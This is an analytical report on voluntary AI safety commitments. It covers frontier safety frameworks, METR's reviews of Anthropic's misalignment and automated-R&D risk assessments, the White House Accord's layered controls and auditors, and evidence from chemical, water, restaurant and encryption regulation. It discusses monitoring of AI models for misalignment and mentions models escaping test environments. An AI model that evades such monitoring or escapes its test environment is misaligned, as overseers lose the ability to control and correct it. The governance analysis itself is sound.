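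Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero and none earned all three points. Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme for detecting insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft earned their points by describing secure research environments and access controls. Some of the zeros mean little, since several signatories hardly develop models and had few weights to steal. The zeros for Meta and Cohere are harder to excuse because both companies do develop models.

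These scores measure what companies disclosed and are only indirect evidence of what they did. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it scored zero, the same as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that describing defences in detail could help a thief, but argued that the companies could probably have disclosed more without harm, since at least one company had publicly satisfied each of the weight-security indicators. That is a good reason to ask for more disclosure, but a zero still doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

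The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

A company can also adopt a safeguard and fail to apply it. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It introduced models with these protections in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this from a report Anthropic published in August 2026. An auditor relying on public documents in 2025 could not have noticed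 the gap. The episode supports voluntary disclosure, since the company disclosed an embarrassing failure, but it also shows that a serious gap can last for months when only the company can see it.

The study also cannot establish what difference the promises made. To make this easier to judge, Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done about each part and what they had changed because of it. They also recommended that commitments state what evidence would count as success and apply only to companies for which they made sense.

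The study is moderately good evidence for the critics' claim that voluntary rules are too weak. After more than a year, no company could show that it had done everything it had promised, and results were weakest for some of the most important protections. But the leading companies, whose models are the most dangerous, did a good deal of what they had promised. The study is better evidence that such promises should be published. Researchers could build the 30 indicators only because the White House had published the promises, and no outsider could do the same for the review framework.

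### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Some published their safety frameworks by the February 2025 deadline, but xAI had only a draft by then and did not publish a finished version until that August.

Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or named a capability that would make them pause development.

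Those scores measure how well a company wrote its promise, not whether it keeps the promise or how carefully it behaves. The criteria also reflect the researchers' view of good practice, which came from industries whose risks are easier to count. Even so, the missing pause thresholds matter a great deal. An if-then commitment is attractive because outsiders can tell when the "if" has happened, which they cannot do when the company has not said what that condition is.

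Companies have also both loosened and tightened their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its framework and said it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. Neither company needed anyone's permission. OpenAI's clause about competitors is understandable, because a careful company that falls behind a reckless one may not make anybody safer. But the clause also makes the promise weakest in a race, when the public would most want to rely on it. The same problem arises in Han and colleagues' model of competing developers when nobody can punish a developer for skipping precautions.

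Anthropic's revision in early 2026 was more controversial. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance that a model was safe, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 dropped this unilateral commitment, according to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose complaints Mowshowitz discussed. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to stay at the frontier and lead competitors to copy its safety practices, which it could hardly do if it stopped developing models.

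In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the policy change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and judged the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and maintains a public roadmap of future safety work. Senior executives and the board also have to approve big advances in capability. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Mowshowitz found it unclear whether Anthropic would follow the stricter rules if its competitors did not.

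Amodei's defence has some force, because a promise written when models were much weaker may turn out to be badly designed, and keeping it could do harm. But the argument would excuse almost any retreat from a promise. Anthropic has also kept adjusting the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing it with the February report has to check whether the thresholds have changed as well as whether the models are closer to them. Readers can at least do this because the thresholds are public. If a company and a government agency agreed to relax an undisclosed threshold, outsiders would not know it had changed.

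### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In the August report, Anthropic also assessed the danger from misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic shared an internal version of the report with METR, so METR's reviewers could compare the published evidence with some of what Anthropic had withheld.

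Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they believed that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

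A reader of the public report could therefore have accepted the correct rating for the wrong reason. The reason matters because capability is the part of the argument most likely to change. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, the next model may not be safe, whereas good monitoring might remain useful for longer. The withheld examples made Anthropic's conclusion look more fragile, though they did not overturn it.

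Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report, so they could not look for problems that Anthropic's staff had left out. Anthropic also had the right to block the review or redact any part of it. It chose to do neither, and the reviewers said that its comments had changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much better access for a second review, published on November 5. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said that models Anthropic had by July 15 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company that judges whether it has crossed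 its own threshold has a reason to decide that it has not, so a second opinion based on private data is especially useful here.

METR also estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that outsiders could not check the figure properly because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

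That is a respectable reason for secrecy, and it resembles the government's reason for hiding test items. The secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive contributed. As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. This tells the public where the gap is. The White House withheld all seven pages of the review framework and has given no comparable account of them.

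Outside review may also improve what a company publishes. METR released two versions of a review in May 2026, and the later one covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report (METR, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic was willing to correct its account, although METR could not have required it to.

Anthropic has since made METR a stronger promise. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications and can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of how its models are built. METR may describe each removal in general terms and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.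 Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors, whereas METR's access still depends on company policy. Mother Jones also reported that critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR criticised Anthropic in both reviews, which counts against the suspicion that it has become lenient, but a less confident evaluator might well write more cautiously.

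### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord of September 2026 would extend outside assessment to all six companies that signed it. It calls for four layers of control:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
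| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal teams and outside assessors |

The design is sensible because the engineers who build a control are poorly placed to notice its faults, an internal team may be reluctant to embarrass its colleagues, and an outside auditor needs someone senior to report to. It is also better targeted than the 2023 commitments, since it covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models rather than every business that sells AI.

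The auditor's task is narrow. According to the Accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass even if its controls were intended to do little. The Accord sets no minimum level of safety, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, but until those standards exist, one company's clean audit may not be comparable to another's.

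The Accord also does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. Its auditors could work on terms like METR's, or they could need the company's permission to say anything, as SecureBio does. The Accord does not penalize a company for hiring a lenient auditor or ignoring a harsh one. Boards will receive the reports and can act on them, but directors also have a duty to the company, which may be falling behind its competitors.

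The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on a timetable in December, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it aims to hold the board committee's meeting by the same date.

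These deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can check whether companies meet them. But they mostly cover setup. A company could meet its commitment by hiring an auditor on December 31, before the auditor has examined anything, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board meeting is even weaker because it uses the verb "aim." In early December, it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet any of the dates.

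Incomplete participation is another weakness. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies had made the 2023 promises, and Microsoft was among the best at showing how it protected model weights. They may have had good reasons not to sign, such as existing safeguards or a different role in the industry. Because the Accord's text and signatures are public, customers can at least ask why they did not sign.

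### How publishing a promise can make it enforceable

Publication may have given the Accord some legal force, even though no statute requires companies to follow it.

The Federal Trade Commission has used consumer-protection law to enforce promises that companies did not have to make. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the commission adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. For example, federal law has never required most websites to publish a privacy policy, but the commission can sue a company that publishes one and then breaks it. In 2014, Snapchat settled the commission's charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear, when recipients had several easy ways to save them.

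An AI company could face a similar case if it told customers that an independent auditor was checking its safeguards when none was. A precise claim would make the case stronger, because courts tend to dismiss vague boasts. A phrase like "robust internal controls" might count as one, but anyone can understand a promise to hire an auditor by a particular date. Missing that date would not necessarily be deception, but the commission would have a much stronger case if the company had never meant to keep the promise or kept advertising it after breaking it.

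This kind of enforcement has several weaknesses. The commission would have to show that the promise was likely to matter to customers, who may care more about price and quality than about a laboratory's insider-threat programme. A first violation often leads only to an order to change conduct, and large fines are reserved for companies that break the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 order. The commission may also be reluctant to sue when the president wants AI companies to regulate themselves, though state attorneys general can bring cases under their own consumer laws.

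A company can also protect itself by openly changing its promise before it changes its behaviour. Anthropic announced version 3 of its policy, so a customer would struggle to argue that the company still claimed to follow version 2. People who relied on the old commitment may feel betrayed without having been legally deceived. Consumer law therefore does more to discourage companies from lying about their current practices than to stop them from lowering their standards.

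The other route is a negligence suit, in which an injured person argues that a company failed to take reasonable care. Other companies' practices are evidence of what is reasonable, but they are not conclusive. In 1928, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still found the tugs at fault, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

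Published AI commitments could play a similar role. If a model caused serious harm and its developer had no outside auditor, the victim's lawyers could point out that six leading companies had described such audits as critical to safety. They could use this against a company that signed the commitments and failed to follow through, and perhaps against one that never signed. The developer could answer that its promise went beyond what reasonable care requires. Judges have some reason to accept this argument, because companies would make fewer ambitious promises if every promise became a legal minimum. The victim would also have to prove that the missing audit caused the injury, which would be difficult with a system that even its makers do not fully understand.

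An unpublished promise largely escapes both kinds of law. A customer who never heard the promise was not misled by it, and lawyers cannot easily cite an industry practice unknown outside the industry. A court can order a company to hand over private documents during a lawsuit, but the injured person's case has to reach that stage first, and the government could object on national-security grounds, as it already has in the lawsuit over the review framework.

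Companies still face some legal risk when their commitments are secret. Knowingly lying to federal officials about a material fact is a crime even in private, so a company that invented test results for the review could be prosecuted. That law is much less useful against a company that sincerely promised to fix a flaw and later decided not to. If a company advertised that its model had passed the review, that statement would carry the same legal risk as any other public claim.

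## Studies of voluntary programmes and disclosure laws in other industries

An audit can establish what an AI company did after making a promise, but not what it would have done without the promise. Economists have tried to work this out in older industries by comparing firms that joined a voluntary programme with firms that stayed out, and by studying laws that required organisations to publish their failures.

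Comparing members with non-members can mislead because firms that volunteer differ from firms that do not, a problem called selection bias. Suppose every chemical company about to replace its old equipment joins a clean-up scheme. Members' pollution will fall faster than everyone else's even if the scheme does nothing. But if the companies with the most stubborn problems join for advice, a useful scheme can appear to have no effect. Laws are easier to study because a firm usually cannot choose whether a law covers it.

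### Pollution under Responsible Care

The main American chemical trade association set up Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that the codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

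King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They could do so because federal law made larger plants report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members.

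King and Lenox then compared each company with itself before and after it joined, which removes any lasting difference between companies. The gap was no longer statistically significant. This check is weak because only companies that joined or left during the period can affect it, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is decent evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but poor evidence that it slowed them down. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

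Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection bias more directly. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a plant's owner joins but do not otherwise affect that plant's pollution. One was the condition of the owner's other plants. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, which has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Joining the programme then costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although nothing else has changed there.

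Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this method to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to undoing about four years of that decline.

The method assumes that events in New Jersey do not affect pollution in Louisiana except through the programme. If Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would look worse than it was. If Dow's engineers applied lessons from one plant to the other, the programme would look better, so this cannot explain the bad result. The size of the estimate is also uncertain. The working paper, which used fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size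 in some calculations and no clear change in others.

King and Lenox suggested that a voluntary programme might make its members behave worse because membership can make good and bad companies look alike. A company under pressure can join, point to its membership when critics complain, and then make less effort. The AI companies that signed the Accord could deflect criticism in a similar way if their auditors' findings stay private.

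### Accidents under the same programme

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied whether Responsible Care prevented accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They counted 304 such accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants and non-members 1.12, so a simple comparison would suggest that the programme made plants more dangerous.

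To correct for selection bias, the researchers used federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that already had to cut these pollutants gave up less by joining the programme, but equipment that cleans exhaust gases should not prevent explosions or falls. After this correction, the programme appeared to prevent most accidents at member plants.

| Accidents a year per 100 member plants | Estimate without the programme | Estimate with it | Reduction |
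|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Related to chemical processes or the programme's codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not statistically significant) |

A 69 per cent reduction in all accidents is impressive, but these estimates are fragile. They imply that, without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. They also imply more process and code-related accidents than total accidents, which is impossible because the first are a subset of the second. The results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, so even if the programme did nothing, chance could produce an effect this large up to one time in ten. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but it is unclear how many.

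Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attributed the contrast with pollution to differences in the costs and benefits for companies. Preventing accidents lowers insurance and liability costs. Managers can do much of this by being attentive, and workers have good reason to help. The programme encouraged managers' attention by making chief executives sign the safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and several of the chemicals involved had no legal limits, so a company might gain little by releasing less of them.

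The accident code was no stricter than the pollution code. According to Coglianese and Nash (2006), it required managers to assess risks, write emergency plans and train staff, but set no minimum level of safety for plants. This suggests a loosely worded promise can work when keeping it is cheap and mostly benefits the company.

AI companies have a similar reason to protect their models from theft and to stop their own agents from damaging their systems. They have less reason to delay a profitable release to prevent strangers from misusing the model, since most of the harm would fall on other people. On this evidence, voluntary commitments are least reliable for the dangers that governments worry about most.

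### When firms follow through

Other voluntary programmes have mixed records too. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cited two studies that found such programmes quite effective at reducing pollution, three that found them ineffective at best, and two that found one programme, Responsible Care, counterproductive. Asking when firms keep their promises is therefore more useful than asking whether voluntary programmes work in general.

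*Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined whether industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 carried out their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

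These findings challenge both sides of the AI debate. Close inspection made voluntary commitments more credible, which counts against relying on promises alone. But firms seem to have kept their promises better when they were not forced to make them, so threatening companies into volunteering may produce commitments that they do not take seriously. In the summer of 2026, American AI developers faced no regular federal inspections but had just seen officials force Anthropic to shut down two models. These conditions were nearly the opposite of those Short and Toffel found helpful.

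In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that successful programmes tend to have pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care eventually gained more of these features, and from 2005 every participant needed independent certification. King wrote that a federal report had credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. Outsiders could find the programme's weaknesses because the law made plants publish their emissions. King and Lenox warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries, and the same is true of research on the White House's unpublished review framework.

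### Drinking-water violations

American law has limited contaminants in drinking water since the 1970s. Suppliers had to report violations to their state governments, and from 1999 they also had to tell their customers in a yearly report. The rule gave officials no new information and the legal limits stayed in place, so it comes close to isolating the effect of publication.

How a supplier had to publish its report depended on how many people it served. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared large suppliers, which had to mail the report to every household, with smaller ones, which only had to make it available. Before the rule, a large supplier committed a violation about once every two years, according to their *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. Mailing the reports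 reduced large suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

The same two researchers and Baker later studied 46,900 suppliers across the country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022). They matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones that only had to provide it on request. After the rule, health violations fell by an average of 0.023 a year among suppliers that had to publish, and rose by 0.016 among the others. The difference between these changes, which removes any trend that affected both groups equally, is 0.039 violations a year, or about a third of the average for suppliers that had to publish. The benefit lasted until at least 2001, when the data end.

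The national study did not clearly confirm that mailing reports to households was better than publishing them in a local newspaper. The effect of publishing also disappeared in a check that excluded suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, so large suppliers may account for much of it. States had correctly reported only about 76 per cent of health violations to the federal government.

Some suppliers may also have reduced their recorded violations without making the water safer. For example, a supplier could have reduced its bacterial violations by adding too much chlorine, which kills bacteria but can create chemicals that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. They could not check whether suppliers had timed their samples to avoid bad results, a practice earlier researchers had found among public water systems.

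The reason publication worked is unclear. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected that suppliers feared complaints from the public. In the national data, however, suppliers responded similarly regardless of their customers' income or politics, so Baker and colleagues thought it more likely that preparing the reports had led managers to improve their procedures. If that is right, a confidential report might have some of the same benefit. But suppliers had already been reporting to officials for years, and although violations were falling before 1998, the suppliers that had to publish did better than similar ones only once the rule applied.

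This is the best evidence in these studies for publishing the results of AI reviews. It gives little guidance on whether to publish thresholds, because the limits on contaminants were already public.

### The disputed restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade after each hygiene inspection. Officials had inspected restaurants for years, but now restaurants displayed the result in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than those with a B, although hygiene scores had not affected revenue before. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

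Some cities in the county did not immediately require restaurants to display their grade cards. Inspectors still issued the cards, but owners could choose whether to display them. Hygiene improved by nearly the same amount whether display was compulsory or voluntary. This gives some support to De Mooy's proposal to let AI companies advertise that a model has completed the government's review. But officials had inspected every restaurant and designed a standard card, and owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

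The fall in hospital admissions made the study famous, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined that result with many more years of data. It found that a large salmonella outbreak, which public health researchers had traced mainly to one egg ranch, had struck Southern California before the grades began. Infections then fell across the region, including in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

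| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced the new grades in 1998, they found a similar apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospital admissions in Los Angeles still fell sharply compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

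That is possible, but it does not explain why infections were falling before 1998 or why they then fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so it is still reasonable to believe that the grades influenced customers and restaurants, but it is much less clear that they reduced hospital admissions.

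Grades can also be unreliable. In *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, Ho found that New York's inspectors were too inconsistent with one another for a grade to mean much. The Accord could have a similar problem if six auditors each use a different method.

Ho and colleagues described the wider research on disclosure as mixed. A 2014 review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman had found little data showing that disclosure policies work, and presented the Los Angeles study as a model of success. Publishing ratings for nursing homes had only a small effect on which homes patients chose. Report cards for heart surgery apparently did harm by changing which patients hospitals were willing to treat. An AI developer could similarly avoid tests that its model might fail.

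### What carries over to frontier AI

The chemical and water studies relied on large numbers of organisations, which the frontier AI industry does not have. Only six companies signed the Accord, and the companies that declined may differ from them in many other ways. If the signatories become safer, nobody will be able to tell how much of the improvement came from signing and how much from those other differences.

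A small group of companies may still find voluntary rules easier to keep. In a large industry, a company can do nothing and expect others to protect the industry's reputation. King and Lenox noted that a company as large as DuPont has more reason to act alone, because it would suffer so much of the harm if the public turned against chemicals. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position, and they can monitor each other more easily than 160 chemical companies can, at least where their promises are public.

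Measurement is even harder when disasters are rare. The chemical plants had about 1.3 serious accidents a year for every 100 plants. At that rate, six AI developers would together average fewer than one accident in ten years, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that their rules worked. Food poisoning is far more common, but Ho and colleagues still found that a few outbreaks accounted for most hospital admissions and that sound methods could miss a substantial effect.

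Researchers would therefore have to count lesser failures, such as dangerous answers, escapes from test environments or flaws left unfixed after a deadline. The water studies likewise counted violations rather than illnesses. But companies may reduce the failures that researchers count and neglect the rest.

Rapid change in AI would make even those counts hard to compare from year to year. Baker and colleagues stopped their analysis in 2001 because new water standards were about to take effect, which would have made later results hard to interpret. AI companies replace their models and tests far more often than water standards change. A fall in reported failures could mean that the models are safer or that the tests are out of date. Examiners could reduce this problem by keeping some test items secret and unchanged for several years, although these items would gradually become less relevant.

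Disclosures about water and restaurants also differ from AI safety reports because their readers drink the water and eat the food, and so have a personal reason to care about the results. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, in a project with the city of San Francisco, cut purchase intentions by 12 per cent for restaurants with low scores compared with the others. A software company that buys access to a frontier model is unlikely to be the victim if somebody else uses the model to make a biological weapon, so it may prefer the more capable model even after reading a bad safety report. Publishing results may therefore put less commercial pressure on AI developers than it put on restaurants, unless regulators, insurers or courts also act on what they read.

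## Historical cases of unpublished review

The public could read the rules in most of those programmes. American officials have also reviewed encryption exports, foreign-owned telephone companies and research on dangerous pathogens under rules or findings that outsiders could not see. The nuclear power industry set up its own confidential inspections, which have the best record of the four.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

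Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad. Until late 1996, the US government treated most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed the State Department's permission to export it. The NSA judged whether exports posed a risk to national security. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study the Defense Department had requested, noted that the State Department also had real influence over the decisions.

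Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys a codebreaker may have to try. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. The study's committee found no analysis behind this limit and suspected a political compromise. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 computer.

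The 40-bit limit was public, but companies could not rely on finding the rest of the rules. Officials published the detailed technical conditions in a State Department newsletter rather than the Federal Register, so they could change them without asking for public comment. They usually let banks and American-controlled firms abroad have stronger encryption, but no regulation mentioned this practice or how strong the encryption could be. Officials did not always give a reason for refusing a licence, and some reasons were classified. Companies could not appeal to any independent body.

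Nearly every company that testified to the committee complained that the process was unpredictable. One had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had called approval a formality. Small firms without specialist lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

Officials replied that they approved nearly all applications, usually within weeks. Both sides were right, because the NSA negotiated with companies before they applied, and companies did not submit products that the NSA had warned them would fail. The yearly figures that De Mooy wants on AI reviews could mislead in the same way if officials counted only formal requests.

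Several companies would speak to the committee only in confidence because they feared that criticism would hurt their next application. The committee concluded that a lack of protest did not show support. Altman's description of the Astra review as "productive" deserves similar caution. He may have meant it, but OpenAI will need officials' goodwill for its next model.

The committee also gave the case against clear rules. Companies tend to go up to a published limit or design around it, and officials cannot list every undesirable product in advance. Many outsiders also took the 40-bit limit as a clue to the NSA's abilities, assuming it could easily break any encryption it let companies export. Hiding the limit would not have prevented this, because anyone could examine the products on sale.

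In 1993, the US government tried a voluntary approach with the Clipper Chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority obtain the keys. According to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, only two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were favourable. Because the encryption method was classified, the government asked a panel of outside experts to examine it, and they found no significant weakness. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and still encrypt their calls. The panel had missed this flaw because it was in the access system, not the encryption method they examined. Experts reviewing a secret system can correctly answer the question officials ask and still miss a serious problem outside it.

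### The Bernstein case and the rules of 2000

In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish a short encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials said he needed one for both. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department said the paper was not restricted.

A federal judge ruled for Bernstein in December 1996. President Clinton had just moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which published its rules at the end of that month. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that these rules gave easier treatment to 56-bit products if the company promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. For other products, officials decided case by case whether an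 export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president.

Bernstein won again in 1997, and won on appeal by two votes to one in May 1999. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable text of a program, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. She found that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" to restrain speech. The 90-day limit gave applicants little protection because the president had no deadline after a referral, and rejected applicants could not go to court. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it makes a computer do, not for the ideas it expresses.

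The appeals court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and it never became binding precedent. The opinion is still a useful warning about publication, because the Commerce Department's rules were public but applicants could not tell from them what officials would approve or when they would decide. The June 2026 order on AI has a similar gap, since it sets no time limit on the trusted partners' early access.

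In January 2000, the department issued much clearer rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers, usually after a technical review. It listed criteria for classifying a product as retail, such as how widely the company sold it and whether buyers could modify it. A company could start exporting 30 days after submitting a complete request unless officials told it otherwise, and it could appeal against a classification. Exports of non-retail products to foreign governments still needed a licence. The rules did not require the NSA to publish its codebreaking methods. De Mooy's proposal that a company could release its AI model if reviewers missed their deadline works in much the same way.

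It is unclear how far Bernstein's lawsuit caused the change. Software companies had also lobbied for it, and the bureau promised to act if looser European rules put American exporters at a disadvantage.

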